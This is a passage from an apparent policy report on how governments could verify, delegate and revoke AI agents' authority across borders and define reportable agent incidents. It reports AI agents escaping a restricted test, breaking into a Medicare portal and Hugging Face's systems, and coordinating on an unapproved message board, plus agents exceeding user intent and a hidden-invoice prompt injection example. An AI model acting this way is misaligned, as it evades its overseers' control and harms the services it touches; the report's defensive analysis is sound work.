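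The NCCoE plans to demonstrate the tenets with commercial products and publish a practice guide. An allied profile could borrow much from the tenets, but they are meant for organisations managing their own systems, and Biometric Update mentions none on recognising foreign issuers. Following all ten would make the logistics firm's agent well behaved and well documented, but country C might still reject its credential.

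### Whose issuers should country C trust?

The simplest answer is a global root, a single trust anchor that every country accepts. The vLEI comes close for companies, since every credential traces back to the same foundation. A relying party needs only one entry in its list, and a firm needs only one credential worldwide. But everyone then depends on whoever controls the root. A government in a sanctions dispute might fear exclusion, and anyone who stole the root's private key could forge agent credentials that every country would accept.

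Countries could instead recognise each other's issuers in pairs. Each government would keep full control, and two close allies could start quickly. But connecting n countries takes n(n − 1)/2 agreements, so the five countries behind the May guidance would need 10, and the 22 whose leaders signed September's Call for Control would need 231. Each agreement would also need attention whenever an issuer changed its keys.

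A shared directory avoids most of that work. Each country adds the issuers it vouches for to a single list, and the others download the list and decide which entries to accept. Passports have worked this way since 2007, through the Public Key Directory of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency.

A modern passport has a chip containing the holder's details and photograph, signed by the issuing country. The signing key has a certificate from a national authority, which acts as that country's trust anchor. When the holder arrives in another country, the border system checks the signature on the chip, then the signing key's certificate, and then the national authority that issued the certificate. ICAO's directory distributes the certificates, along with lists of those that countries have revoked. It also carries "master lists", in which a government publishes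 the foreign national authorities it has verified.

ICAO runs the directory of passport certificates and checks that entries meet the technical rules, but it is not a global root of trust. Each country decides whom to trust, and listing a country's certificate does not oblige anyone to admit its citizens. Governments with poor relations can therefore use the same directory. This makes it the most promising model for agents, because allied governments could share the technical infrastructure while each still decides whom to trust.

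The comparison is weaker in other respects. A passport lasts for up to ten years, whereas a customs agent may exist for ten minutes. An international directory couldn't realistically list every agent, but it could list the certificates used to verify them, as ICAO's directory does for passports. Those certificates could last as long as the ones behind passports. ICAO's rules require countries to issue new revocation lists at least every 90 days, with faster notice if a signing key is compromised. Revocation speed matters more for agents, because a compromised issuer could vouch for millions of false ones in 90 days.

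Passports also have one obvious issuer in each country, the government, while agent credentials would mostly come from private companies, including cloud providers and perhaps the operators themselves. Each government would have to decide which companies to list, and other governments would want to know how it decided. The European Union offers a partial precedent. Each member state publishes a signed list of the companies approved to provide legally recognised electronic signatures and seals, and the European Commission publishes a list of those lists. Member states can rely on each other's entries because they share a law on how to inspect the companies, but a wider group of allies has no such law.

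Private issuers can fail badly. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer of web certificates, and created false certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers removed the company from their lists of trusted issuers, and it went bankrupt within weeks. The removal protected users but disrupted Dutch government websites that had relied on DigiNotar's genuine certificates. An agent directory would need a quick way to remove an issuer, and honest operators would need a second issuer.

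Finally, a border officer can compare a traveller's face with the passport photograph, whereas the customs server can usually establish only that an agent holds the right key, not that the program holding it is the one named in the credential. An agent can also pretend to be a person, which John Fiske of the Kantara Initiative considers one of the biggest risks. It may, for example, be able to fill in the form meant for humans. If customs demands credentials only from visitors who admit to being agents, dishonest operators will pass their agents off as people.

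### Tracking, exclusion and misplaced trust

An agent identity that is accepted everywhere can also be used to track the person behind the agent from one service to the next. Customs officials have good reason to know which firm filed a declaration, but a person whose agent looks up clinics or lawyers may not want each website to learn whose agent it is or share that information with other sites.

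Part of the answer is selective disclosure, which lets the holder of a credential reveal some fields and hide the rest. In one common method, the issuer mixes each field with a random value, computes a fingerprint of the result and signs the fingerprints instead of the fields. The agent hands over only the fields a service needs, with their random values. The service recomputes those fingerprints and checks that they match the signed ones. So an agent could prove that an approved issuer knows who its operator is without naming the operator. If the agent later caused damage, investigators could ask the issuer for the name through legal channels.

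Sites can still recognise an agent that shows the same signature and public key at each of them, even with every field hidden. Issuing a batch of credentials and using each one once prevents this but makes more work for the issuer. Country C may also need months to obtain a name held by an issuer in country B, which is too slow to be much use during an attack.

Small developers worry instead that fees and audits a cloud company would barely notice could shut out a student or a volunteer project, and that large vendors could require their own credentials for access. South warns that proprietary identity systems would also force developers to build a separate connection for each vendor. But having no barrier causes problems too. The Model Context Protocol, a popular way of connecting agents to tools, relied on a method that let any program register itself and obtain credentials, which South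 criticises for creating large numbers of anonymous clients.

The usual compromise is to match the level of assurance (how thoroughly an identity has been checked) to the risk of the action. NIST already does this for people, with three levels of identity proofing. An agent might need no credential to read a public page, and one from a free, automated issuer to submit a routine form. Amending a customs record or claiming a refund could require a verified legal entity and a private key stored in tamper-resistant hardware. Most hobbyists would never face the highest level of checks.

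Under this compromise, ordinary searches like those that preceded the Medicare break-in would probably fall into the lowest level, so investigators would still have no name. Services that want better attribution would have to require some credential from harmless visitors too. A low-cost credential that reveals only its issuer might be a tolerable middle ground for government portals, though not for the whole web.

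Verifying an agent's identity does not establish how it will behave. Dominic Forrest of the identity company iProov says in Biometric Update's conference report that an agent can authenticate with a valid passkey although nobody has verified what it specifically intends to do. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so even a perfect identity check does not guarantee what the agent will do afterward.

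A credential still helps a service find the operator, refuse its agents in future and distinguish them from everyone else's. But a service may relax its checks once it sees a valid one, as the company did in the May guidance's procurement example. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of Mitiga, recommends that the receiving organisation keep its own logs out of the agent's reach and treat the agent's account of itself as an unverified claim. Mitiga sells security services, but the advice is sound. Even when the credential is good, Country C's customs service should record what the agent did to its declarations and check every request against what the furniture maker actually allowed.

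## How can an agent's authority be delegated, limited and withdrawn across borders?

Country C's customs service needs a software-readable record of what the furniture maker allowed so that it can check a request against it. Many online services already use a standard for this called OAuth, which lets people give a program limited access to an account without giving it their password. OAuth works better for one step of delegation than for several, and it cannot establish that the person wanted a permitted action.

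### One grant, step by step

Suppose the furniture maker has an account with customs in country C. When the logistics firm's agent asks for access, the furniture maker's export manager sees a page from the customs authorization server, the system that issues permissions. The page lists the permissions requested, called scopes, such as "submit declarations". The manager signs in and approves.

The server then issues an access token, often a signed list of statements called claims. The claims typically record whose authority the token carries, which service it is for, which scopes it includes and when it expires. The agent attaches the token to every request. The customs filing system checks the signature and expiry time, confirms that the token is meant for customs, and compares the scopes with the request.

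OAuth scopes are imprecise, so "submit declarations" covers a container of chemicals as well as a container of chairs. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests replaces the short label with structured details, such as one declaration, for chairs, up to a stated value. But the service has to be able to process those details, and Otsuka and colleagues note that OAuth has no standard way to match scopes to what agents can do.

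South warns that agents bypass the permission checks that services build into their programming interfaces when they operate a web browser as a person would. If the manager lends the agent a password and the agent fills in the ordinary customs form, no token limits what it does.

### Adding a sub-agent abroad

Now suppose the logistics firm's agent hands the filing to a sub-agent run by a customs broker in country D. If the sub-agent used the firm's token, customs might not know that a broker was involved. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes a better method, in which a program exchanges one token for another. The sub-agent sends the authorization server the token carrying the furniture maker's permission and a token proving its own identity. The server checks both and issues a new token.

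For cross-border work, the new token must record a delegation, because customs needs to know both whose authority is being used and who is using it. Such a token lists the furniture maker as the subject and the sub-agent as the actor. The server can also nest earlier actors inside the entry for the current one. Customs would then see the broker's sub-agent acting for the furniture maker, with the logistics firm's agent as the previous link. The token could instead allow impersonation, but then it would name only the furniture maker, and customs could not tell the sub-agent from the furniture maker itself.

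*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where the furniture maker has no account in country C. The sub-agent asks an authorization server in country B, where the furniture maker has an account, for a signed grant addressed to the customs authorization server in country C. In the paper's example, the grant lasts 60 seconds. The sub-agent takes it to the customs server, which checks the signature and issues its own access token, so the filing system never has to read a foreign one.

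The customs server must already trust the key of the server in country B, so the problem of foreign issuers arises again. Both servers may also add, change or remove claims. They might translate the furniture maker's company number into a trader number that customs recognises, or leave out details that customs does not need. Schwenkschuster and colleagues advise both sides to agree on what the claims mean, but do not define a format for the translated claims. Reaching that agreement could be most of the work for two governments.

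This is nevertheless the most advanced specification for carrying authority across borders. According to *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026), it has been approved by the steering group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. In August 2026 the specification was awaiting publication. One of its six authors works for the NSA, which also helped write the allied guidance of May.

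### What gets lost along the chain

A token can name every agent in the chain, but under the token exchange standard, customs must base its decision on the token's main claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". If customs had banned the logistics firm for past fraud, it still could not refuse the request under the standard merely because the firm's agent was an earlier actor.

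Recording the delegation chain also does not limit the permissions passed along it. Security engineers want each delegation to pass on some or all of the delegator's permissions and no others, a property called attenuation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that token exchange does not structurally enforce this, so a program may request and receive wider scopes than an agent earlier in the chain held. The cross-border specification does direct authorization servers to check that the requested scopes carry no more privilege than the original token. This check is easy when the scopes and the token use labels with the same meanings. But if "amend" includes claiming a refund in country C and not in country B, the server cannot make the comparison without a shared vocabulary.

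Customs also has to trust the issuer of the current token to have copied the earlier steps in the chain of actors faithfully. The draft *OAuth Actor Receipts* explains that a service that sees such a chain usually has no separate proof of those steps. After several exchanges, an agent can have valid credentials while nobody can show that its action falls within the original permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem.

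In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) ran a small test of how permission passes between agents. A made-up medical reimbursement claim went from a client to a patient's agent, then a hospital's agent, then an insurer's agent. Each agent signed its own requests, and a separate record carried the original permission along the chain. They tried 15 kinds of tampering, including impersonating a sender, replaying an old request and changing the beneficiary. The system rejected 14. It missed a widened scope because the software checked that the right participants appeared in the right order, but didn't check whether the hospital had received more authority than the patient's side meant to pass on.

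In another experiment, which is more worrying for governments, the participants protected the permission record with a single shared secret, so anyone who could check the record could also rewrite it. When the researchers made the hospital's agent act dishonestly, it raised the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000, and the insurer's agent accepted the change.

The test used synthetic data, a fixed chain and one computer, so its results cannot be used to estimate how often real systems would fail. The scope test also examined one component in isolation and did not defeat the complete system. But allied countries that shared a secret for checking mandates would face the same problem, because one dishonest or compromised participant could alter everyone's mandates. The party that grants the authority should sign the mandate with a private key that nobody else holds, as an issuer signs an identity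 credential. Processing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. In the researchers' local benchmark, all the security checks together took a median of about 5 milliseconds, excluding network time.

Several proposals would repair the delegation chain. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six profiles for preserving and validating the delegation path. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) would give organisations a consistent way to represent actors. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, 2026) proposes a separate signed document for each transfer of authority. A service would accept an action only if every document in the chain was genuine and current, and granted no more authority than the one before it.

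These ideas are similar, but they do not yet amount to agreement. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes the common position as a shared intuition among a few early sources. DeCock cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts proposed to the IETF's OAuth group alone. An allied framework that picked one of those drafts now would probably have to change it later, but it could safely require a signature from the original grantor and permissions that never widen.

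### What a grant should record

A technically perfect chain is of little use if the export manager had no right to bind the company. The World Bank and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, have worked on this legal side of the problem. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports on a webinar of 11 November at which the bank's Marie Eichholtzer distinguished three ideas. Representation is the basis on which someone acts for another person or organisation, a mandate is a defined grant of authority, and delegation is passing that authority on where the mandate permits it.

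Eichholtzer listed what every grant should record. The table applies her list to the customs example and compares it with what the token exchange standard provides.

| What to record | Customs example | Place in a token |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The furniture maker | The subject |
| Grantor | The export manager who approved the access | No separate field |
| Actor | The broker's sub-agent | The current actor |
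| Permitted acts and limits | Submit one declaration for chairs, up to a stated value | Scopes, or structured details if the service supports them |
| Individual or joint action | Whether a second director must also approve | No field |
| Validity and status | Valid until Friday unless withdrawn | An expiry time, but current status needs a separate check |
| Onward delegation | The firm may use one broker, who may not pass the job on | An optional field can name who may become the actor |

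The missing information is mostly legal. OAuth was developed for people giving access to their own accounts, so the person who clicks "approve" is usually the person whose authority is being delegated. In a company they are different, and some companies require two signatures.

Current public systems have similar weaknesses. Eichholtzer rated them strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, because many countries have a national digital identity. She rated them partial at establishing whom an agent acts for, and weak at proving that somebody may represent a company, because the only proof is often an entry in an administrative record. The means to check whether a particular action is within an agent's mandate are still "to be built". Authenticating the approver, which governments do best, matters least once an agent has started work. Eichholtzer's ratings are broad judgements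 rather than measurements, but they fit the technical evidence.

A service can check a mandate by keeping the record itself, asking an authoritative source, or accepting signed evidence that the agent carries. Finland's Suomi.fi e-Authorizations service takes the second approach, letting online services check in real time whether one party may act for another. Such a register gives foreign services an up-to-date answer, but each service needs a connection to it. Eichholtzer compares a signed credential to a sealed letter of authority. Customs could check the credential without a network connection, but it may be out of date. Customs could sensibly combine the two methods by accepting the credential for routine declarations and querying the register in country B before paying a refund.

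### A valid token and the wrong action

One of the logistics firm's other clients competes with the furniture maker. This competitor could send the firm an invoice containing hidden text that instructs any agent reading it to amend the furniture maker's last declaration. The competitor has no right to change that record, but the agent does, and it holds a valid token to prove it. If the agent follows the instruction, customs sees a genuine token with the right scope from a known firm and accepts the amendment.

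This is the confused deputy problem described in the May guidance. Checking the agent's credentials more carefully does not help, because they are valid. Identity checks establish who is making a request, and scopes define what kinds of request that party may make, but neither records why the agent is making the request or what input prompted it.

An agent can also gain broader permissions than its user approved, even when no attacker is involved. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, but then issues a credential that permits sending any mail. The mail service correctly validates the credential and would deliver anything to anyone. Zhou and Zhang propose testing whether a system's controls allow only effects that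 the approved policy also allows. The mail system fails this test, although each part works as designed.

Narrower tokens reduce the harm a confused agent can do, but customs cannot use them to detect that the agent is confused. If the furniture maker's token covered only today's declaration, the competitor's instruction to amend last month's would fail. An instruction to enter the wrong value in today's declaration would still succeed, because the token permits the agent to fill in values.

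Combinations of permitted actions are harder to limit. *Bounded Agents* (2026) observes that a token allowing an agent to read documents and send email does not forbid it from emailing confidential documents to an outsider. It proposes keeping a history of the agent's actions, with budgets, and rejecting prohibited combinations. Zhou and Zhang note that the paper's guarantee assumes that the restrictions are adequate and that decisions are made one at a time. The second condition is harder to meet if the agent reads the documents in country B and sends the email in country D, where another operator keeps the history.

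Limits on totals can fail in a similar way. Suppose the furniture maker authorizes a single refund claim, and the logistics firm's agent gives two sub-agents a token for one claim each. Both could stay within their own limits and still file two claims between them. Zhou and Zhang recommend that an agent reserve part of the shared limit before acting, and that the system check and reserve in one indivisible step so that two agents cannot both take the last item. Customs could keep that count for its own refunds, but when a limit covers services in several countries, someone has to keep the count for all of them.

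Other researchers tackle the hidden instruction itself. One system in the survey, CaMeL, separates planning a task from processing outside data and tracks where each value came from, so an invoice could supply a price but not a new task. This looks like the most direct defence against the competitor's attack. But it would not correct a false price in the invoice, and because it runs inside the logistics firm's own software, customs abroad would have to trust the firm's claim that it was running.

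DeCock writes that "human approval" now often means that the agent asks a question on the user's own screen, which a service such as customs has no way to verify. DeCock describes an early draft that would let the service check. When an agent attempts a sensitive operation, the service refuses and returns a signed description of exactly what the agent asked for. The agent has to pass this description unaltered to an authorization server, because any change would break the signature. The server finds the right person to approve the operation and issues a token for that operation only. The agent then tries again, and the service checks that the token matches the request.

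In the customs case, the export manager would see a request to amend last month's declaration and would probably wonder why. This draft is therefore the strongest proposal against a confused deputy, if the person reads the request. South expects users to face thousands of authorization requests as agents spread, and to start approving them by reflex. Approving a request without reading it is worse in one respect than having no approval step, because the log will still record that a human agreed.

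### How quickly can authority end?

If the furniture maker discovers the problem and withdraws the permission, the authorization server registers the change at once, but the customs filing system may not. If the filing system checks only each token's expiry time, it will keep accepting requests until the token expires.

The following figures are illustrative and assume an agent that makes five requests a second.

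| What ends the authority | Longest delay | Further actions | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry, with 60 minutes left | 60 minutes | 18,000 | Little, until something goes wrong |
| Expiry, with 5 minutes left | 5 minutes | 1,500 | Frequent renewals |
| A revocation signal | 10 seconds | 50 | A standing connection between issuer and service |

Shortening token lifetimes is the simplest improvement, because customs does not have to change anything. A five-minute token must be renewed 12 times an hour, so the forty copies that the logistics firm runs on a busy day need 480 renewals an hour, which is a light load for a server. But if the issuer is down for more than five minutes, every honest agent that depends on it will stop.

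Customs could instead ask the issuer about each token as it arrives. *OAuth Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised this query and the issuer's reply, which indicates whether the token is still active. Asking every time closes nearly the whole gap, but one copy of the agent making five requests a second would trigger 18,000 cross-border queries an hour, each delaying the filing. The issuer also learns when and where the agent is working, which raises the tracking problem again. If the issuer does not answer, customs must either refuse a trader who may be honest or accept a token that may have been revoked. Saving each answer for a minute would cut the traffic, but the agent could make up to 300 more requests after its token was revoked.

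With pushed signals, the issuer instead notifies customs when something changes. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines eight types of event, including a revoked session and a changed credential. Its main specification left many choices to developers, so two systems could both support CAEP and still fail to connect. DeCock reports that a working group of the OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body, recommended a stricter profile, with a members' vote due by 10 October 2026. Signals are fast and create little traffic, but both sides have to maintain the connection. If it breaks, customs can't tell the silence from a day without revocations, so short expiry times are still needed as a backstop.

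Sub-agents make every delay longer. Jones and colleagues treat a token exchange as a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the old and new tokens. Revoking the old token therefore doesn't automatically revoke the new one, which may also expire later. Suppose each token lasts five minutes and the furniture maker's withdrawal only prevents renewal of the first. The logistics firm's agent could exchange that token just before it expired, and the broker's sub-agent could do the same with the next. The last token might survive for 15 minutes after the withdrawal, allowing 4,500 more actions. A rule that no token may outlive the one it came from would limit this to five minutes and 1,500 actions.

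Schwenkschuster and colleagues recommend that the authorization server in the destination country not issue refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new access tokens without repeating the authorization process. With a refresh token, the sub-agent could keep renewing its access in country C after the furniture maker had ended the session in country B.

Even immediate revocation has limits. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted or recall information that someone has already received. If a connection fails midway, the logistics firm may not know whether customs received the declaration. Revocation would stop the agent from trying again, but the firm still would not know whether the first attempt worked. Customs therefore needs a way to report the outcome of a request and, where its own law allows, to cancel one.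 Revoking an agent's authority at one service also does not shut the agent down.

### What governments would have to settle

Engineers can build most of this, but they cannot decide what counts as a dangerous action in another country. Under the token exchange standard, each service defines what its own scopes mean. Governments need only a short shared list of the actions that worry them most, such as moving money, amending an official record, disclosing personal data, deleting data and changing somebody's access rights. Each service would map its own operations to the list. An authorization server in country B could then detect that the "amend" scope in country C includes claiming refunds, and refuse to pass that scope on under a narrower mandate.

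The same list could determine when a human must approve an action. The May guidance leaves that choice to the agent's designers or operators, while the draft that DeCock describes gives it to the service. When the operator and the service are in different countries, the service has the better claim to decide, because it will have to repair the damage and cannot inspect the operator's controls. But if every foreign service demanded approval for every form, the export manager would soon stop reading the requests. Governments could agree to require approval for the listed actions and leave the rest to the mandate's limits. They would also have to decide whether anyone at the operator may approve, or only someone who can bind the principal, which is probably the better rule for a refund claim.

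A maximum revocation delay needs a number and a definition of what is measured. An issuer could claim to meet a ten-second limit by counting only the time it takes to send a signal, even if customs reads its messages once an hour. The delay should be measured from when the principal withdraws the authority until every service refuses the agent and its sub-agents. A single limit for all actions would be either too strict for reading public tariffs or too loose for paying refunds. Ten seconds for the listed high-risk actions and five minutes for the others would be a plausible starting point, but nobody appears to have tested such limits across national systems.

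The delay also affects liability. If customs pays a refund eight seconds after the furniture maker withdraws its permission, somebody bears the loss. A fixed limit on the delay would let governments write a simple rule, for example that the principal's side is liable for actions before the deadline and the service for those it accepts afterwards. A service that never received the withdrawal signal would reasonably object that the issuer should pay.

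The hardest question is which country's law determines whether a mandate is valid. Country B's company law may require two directors to approve a refund claim, while country C's customs law may require only one signature but also a locally licensed broker. If the furniture maker becomes insolvent, country B's law may end its mandates the same day, though the tokens remain technically valid until they expire. One workable division would be for country B's law to govern who can bind the furniture maker and when that power ends, and for country C's law to govern what any representative may do at its customs service. The broker in country D complicates this, because D's law may govern the broker's contract for the job. The mandate could name the governing law, as commercial contracts do, but a court in country C might not respect that choice when the country's public revenue was at stake.

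## What should count as a reportable agent incident?

Suppose the hidden text in the competitor's invoice gets the logistics firm's agent to amend the furniture maker's last declaration. Nobody gets hurt, no system breaks down, and the agent's token is valid. Customs officials in country C would want to know what happened, but under most current definitions of an AI incident, nobody would have to tell them.

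Official definitions of an incident differ mainly in what triggers them. For some the trigger is harm to people, property or rights, and for others it is a security breach of a system or its data. In the newest, which three US agencies published on 16 October 2026, the trigger is an agent crossing a limit that its operator set.

### Harm, breached security or a crossed limit

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published the broadest definitions in 2024. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms. The definitions help governments count events in the same way, but they don't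 oblige anyone to report. The European Commission wants the EU's approach to align with the OECD's work.

The EU's AI Act has a stricter version of the OECD's list. A "serious incident" is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that indirect causes count too. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report such incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

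The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models broaden this definition by including cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but they are not binding, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, narrows the definition by limiting reportable violations of fundamental rights to significant ones on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman.

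California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm: a death or injury after somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth doesn't require harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Fischer and Presta note that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, use essentially the same definition.

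In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA dropped the requirement of harm. An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures, even if the actions affect no one outside the operator. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

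The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident under the existing US definition, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, but an agent could also cause a control incident without breaching any computer, for example by making a payment or moving machinery without authorization.

### The two cases under each definition

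OpenAI's agents broke into the Medicare statistics portal and Hugging Face's systems during training or testing, and nobody has reported a physical injury from either event. The table applies each definition to both events. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on either case, so the table's answers are interpretations of the texts.

| Definition | Trigger | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
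|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Harm | Doubtful, unless exposing files counts as harm | Arguable, if disrupting a company's systems harms its property |
| OECD hazard | Plausible harm | Yes | Yes |
| EU serious incident | Serious harm | Probably not | Disputed, though OpenAI reported it |
| Critical safety incident in California, New York and Illinois | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe | No | Not clearly |
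| US control incident | A crossed limit | Yes | Yes |
| US control near miss | A risk of crossing a limit | No, the agent crossed it | No, the agents crossed it |
| US cybersecurity incident | Breached security | Yes | Yes |

The Hugging Face incident comes closest to meeting the states' definition, under the provision on deception. The agents escaped a restricted test and coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. The test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. But a lawyer would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the deception revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met the states' definition.

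Both cases also fit the old cybersecurity definition, because an agent breaking into a server does much the same thing as a human intruder. But they may not be crimes. Fischer and Presta point out that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access, and when an agent acts by itself, it is unclear whose intention that would be.

### The EU's inquiry into OpenAI's disclosure

The European Commission confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified it of the Hugging Face incident (Swissinfo, *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). A week later, officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before disclosing them publicly (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

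According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of them about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, described requests on the same subjects. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, names the recipients as OpenAI and Anthropic and the incidents as the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's three breaches. The AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

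The known steps are requests for information, although news reports have called this an investigation. As of mid-October, the Commission had found no breach of the Act and imposed no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, and none appears to have followed by the end of November. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the models itself, according to Mondaq.

OpenAI may not have owed the Commission a report. Fischer and Presta say the Act's definition arguably does not cover the Hugging Face attack, because the attack led to none of the four listed harms. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI's decision to report doesn't settle whether it had to, because under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which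 OpenAI signed, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports a Commission official as saying that the Act can apply if a model escapes its test and affects the EU market. That reading seems reasonable, since an escaped agent attacking a real company is operating in real-world conditions whether or not anyone planned it. It would help Australia less, because the Medicare agent affected a server outside the EU.

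OpenAI seems to read the duty narrowly. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company filed no incident report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May and looked for security flaws to exploit. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim about security flaws.

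Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, writes that it did. Euractiv wrote ten days later that it did not, and is probably more reliable because it had been questioning the Commission about these reports. Either way, Hennis is right that messages on a dormant website are hard to fit into a definition based on serious harm.

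### When an agent has permission

The existing cybersecurity definition works for break-ins, but not for an agent that causes damage with access somebody gave it. Anthropic (2026) made this argument in March in response to NIST's request for comments on agent security. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user means only last month's emails from that person, but the agent deletes both groups. In another, an agent without access to email passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. In a third, an agent barred from the personnel system works out people's salaries from budgets, job offers and public information.

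The existing definition centres on events "without lawful authority" that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems. Anthropic says these agents arguably had lawful authority because they used only the access they had been given. The salary case did not breach confidentiality in the technical sense either, because the agent was allowed to read every document it used. Anthropic believes NIST's guidance assumes that harm comes from an outside attacker or a person misusing the system. Microsoft made the same objection to the definition, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a summary of the responses.

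Their objection is sound but somewhat overstated. The second part of the existing definition covers violations of security and acceptable-use policies even when no data is at risk. An employer whose policy forbids getting around access restrictions could probably record the calendar message and the salary calculation as incidents. The deleted emails support the objection better, because the agent misunderstood a sentence but broke no rule.

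The October definition may not cover the emails either. The agent went beyond what the user meant, and the agencies count implicit limits, but it was trying to follow an instruction. Anthropic admits that no definition can settle such cases in advance, because the answer depends on the user's intentions and the consequences. It asked NIST for a shared vocabulary instead of a clear dividing line. A shared vocabulary is enough for researchers comparing failures, but a company with a legal duty to report needs to know which incidents it must report.

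The most common request in Wallsten and Oh Lam's summary was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks to agents. Few of the companies and organisations that responded wanted to start again. At a NIST workshop in May, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity similarly argued that the usual stages of incident response still apply, but that agents worsen a specific weakness in each, according to NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*.

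### What does "uninstructed" exclude?

Under the October definition, an action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. A footnote classifies actions as instructed if they are caused by an attacker's prompt injection (instructions planted in material the agent reads) or by a backdoor (a hidden trigger deliberately put in the model). The amended customs declaration would therefore not be a control incident. The National Law Review's test is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

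The exclusion makes sense because different causes need different investigations. After a prompt injection, investigators look for the attacker and the poisoned document, then warn anyone else who may have received it. If nobody instructed the agent, there is no attacker to find. The fault may lie in the model's training or the operator's controls, and other copies of the agent may have it too. According to the National Law Review, the October practices therefore recommend pausing similar agents and checking whether they were involved. If the incident happened during training, the developer should also avoid recovery methods that reinforce the behaviour.

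NIST had already divided its work in a similar way. In *AI Incident Management*, slides for the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) put attacks on AI systems, including prompt injection, in one category and harm from AI misuse or malfunction in another. They planned separate guidance for each.

The cause of an incident is often still unknown when somebody has to decide whether to report it. Microsoft warns in its guidance on AI incidents that investigators may narrow down the contributing factors without finding a single defect, and that ordinary security monitoring misses some of the relevant evidence. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, says existing incident frameworks do not adequately deal with AI decisions whose reasons nobody can observe.

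Anthropic's filing gives a good example, though for another purpose. Many agents save notes for later use. An agent may save its own mistaken conclusion, or an attacker may plant false information for it to save. Either leads to the same failure, perhaps long after the agent read the original document. The October definition counts only the agent's own mistake as a control incident, but an operator looking at the bad note may be unable to tell whether the agent or an attacker caused the error.

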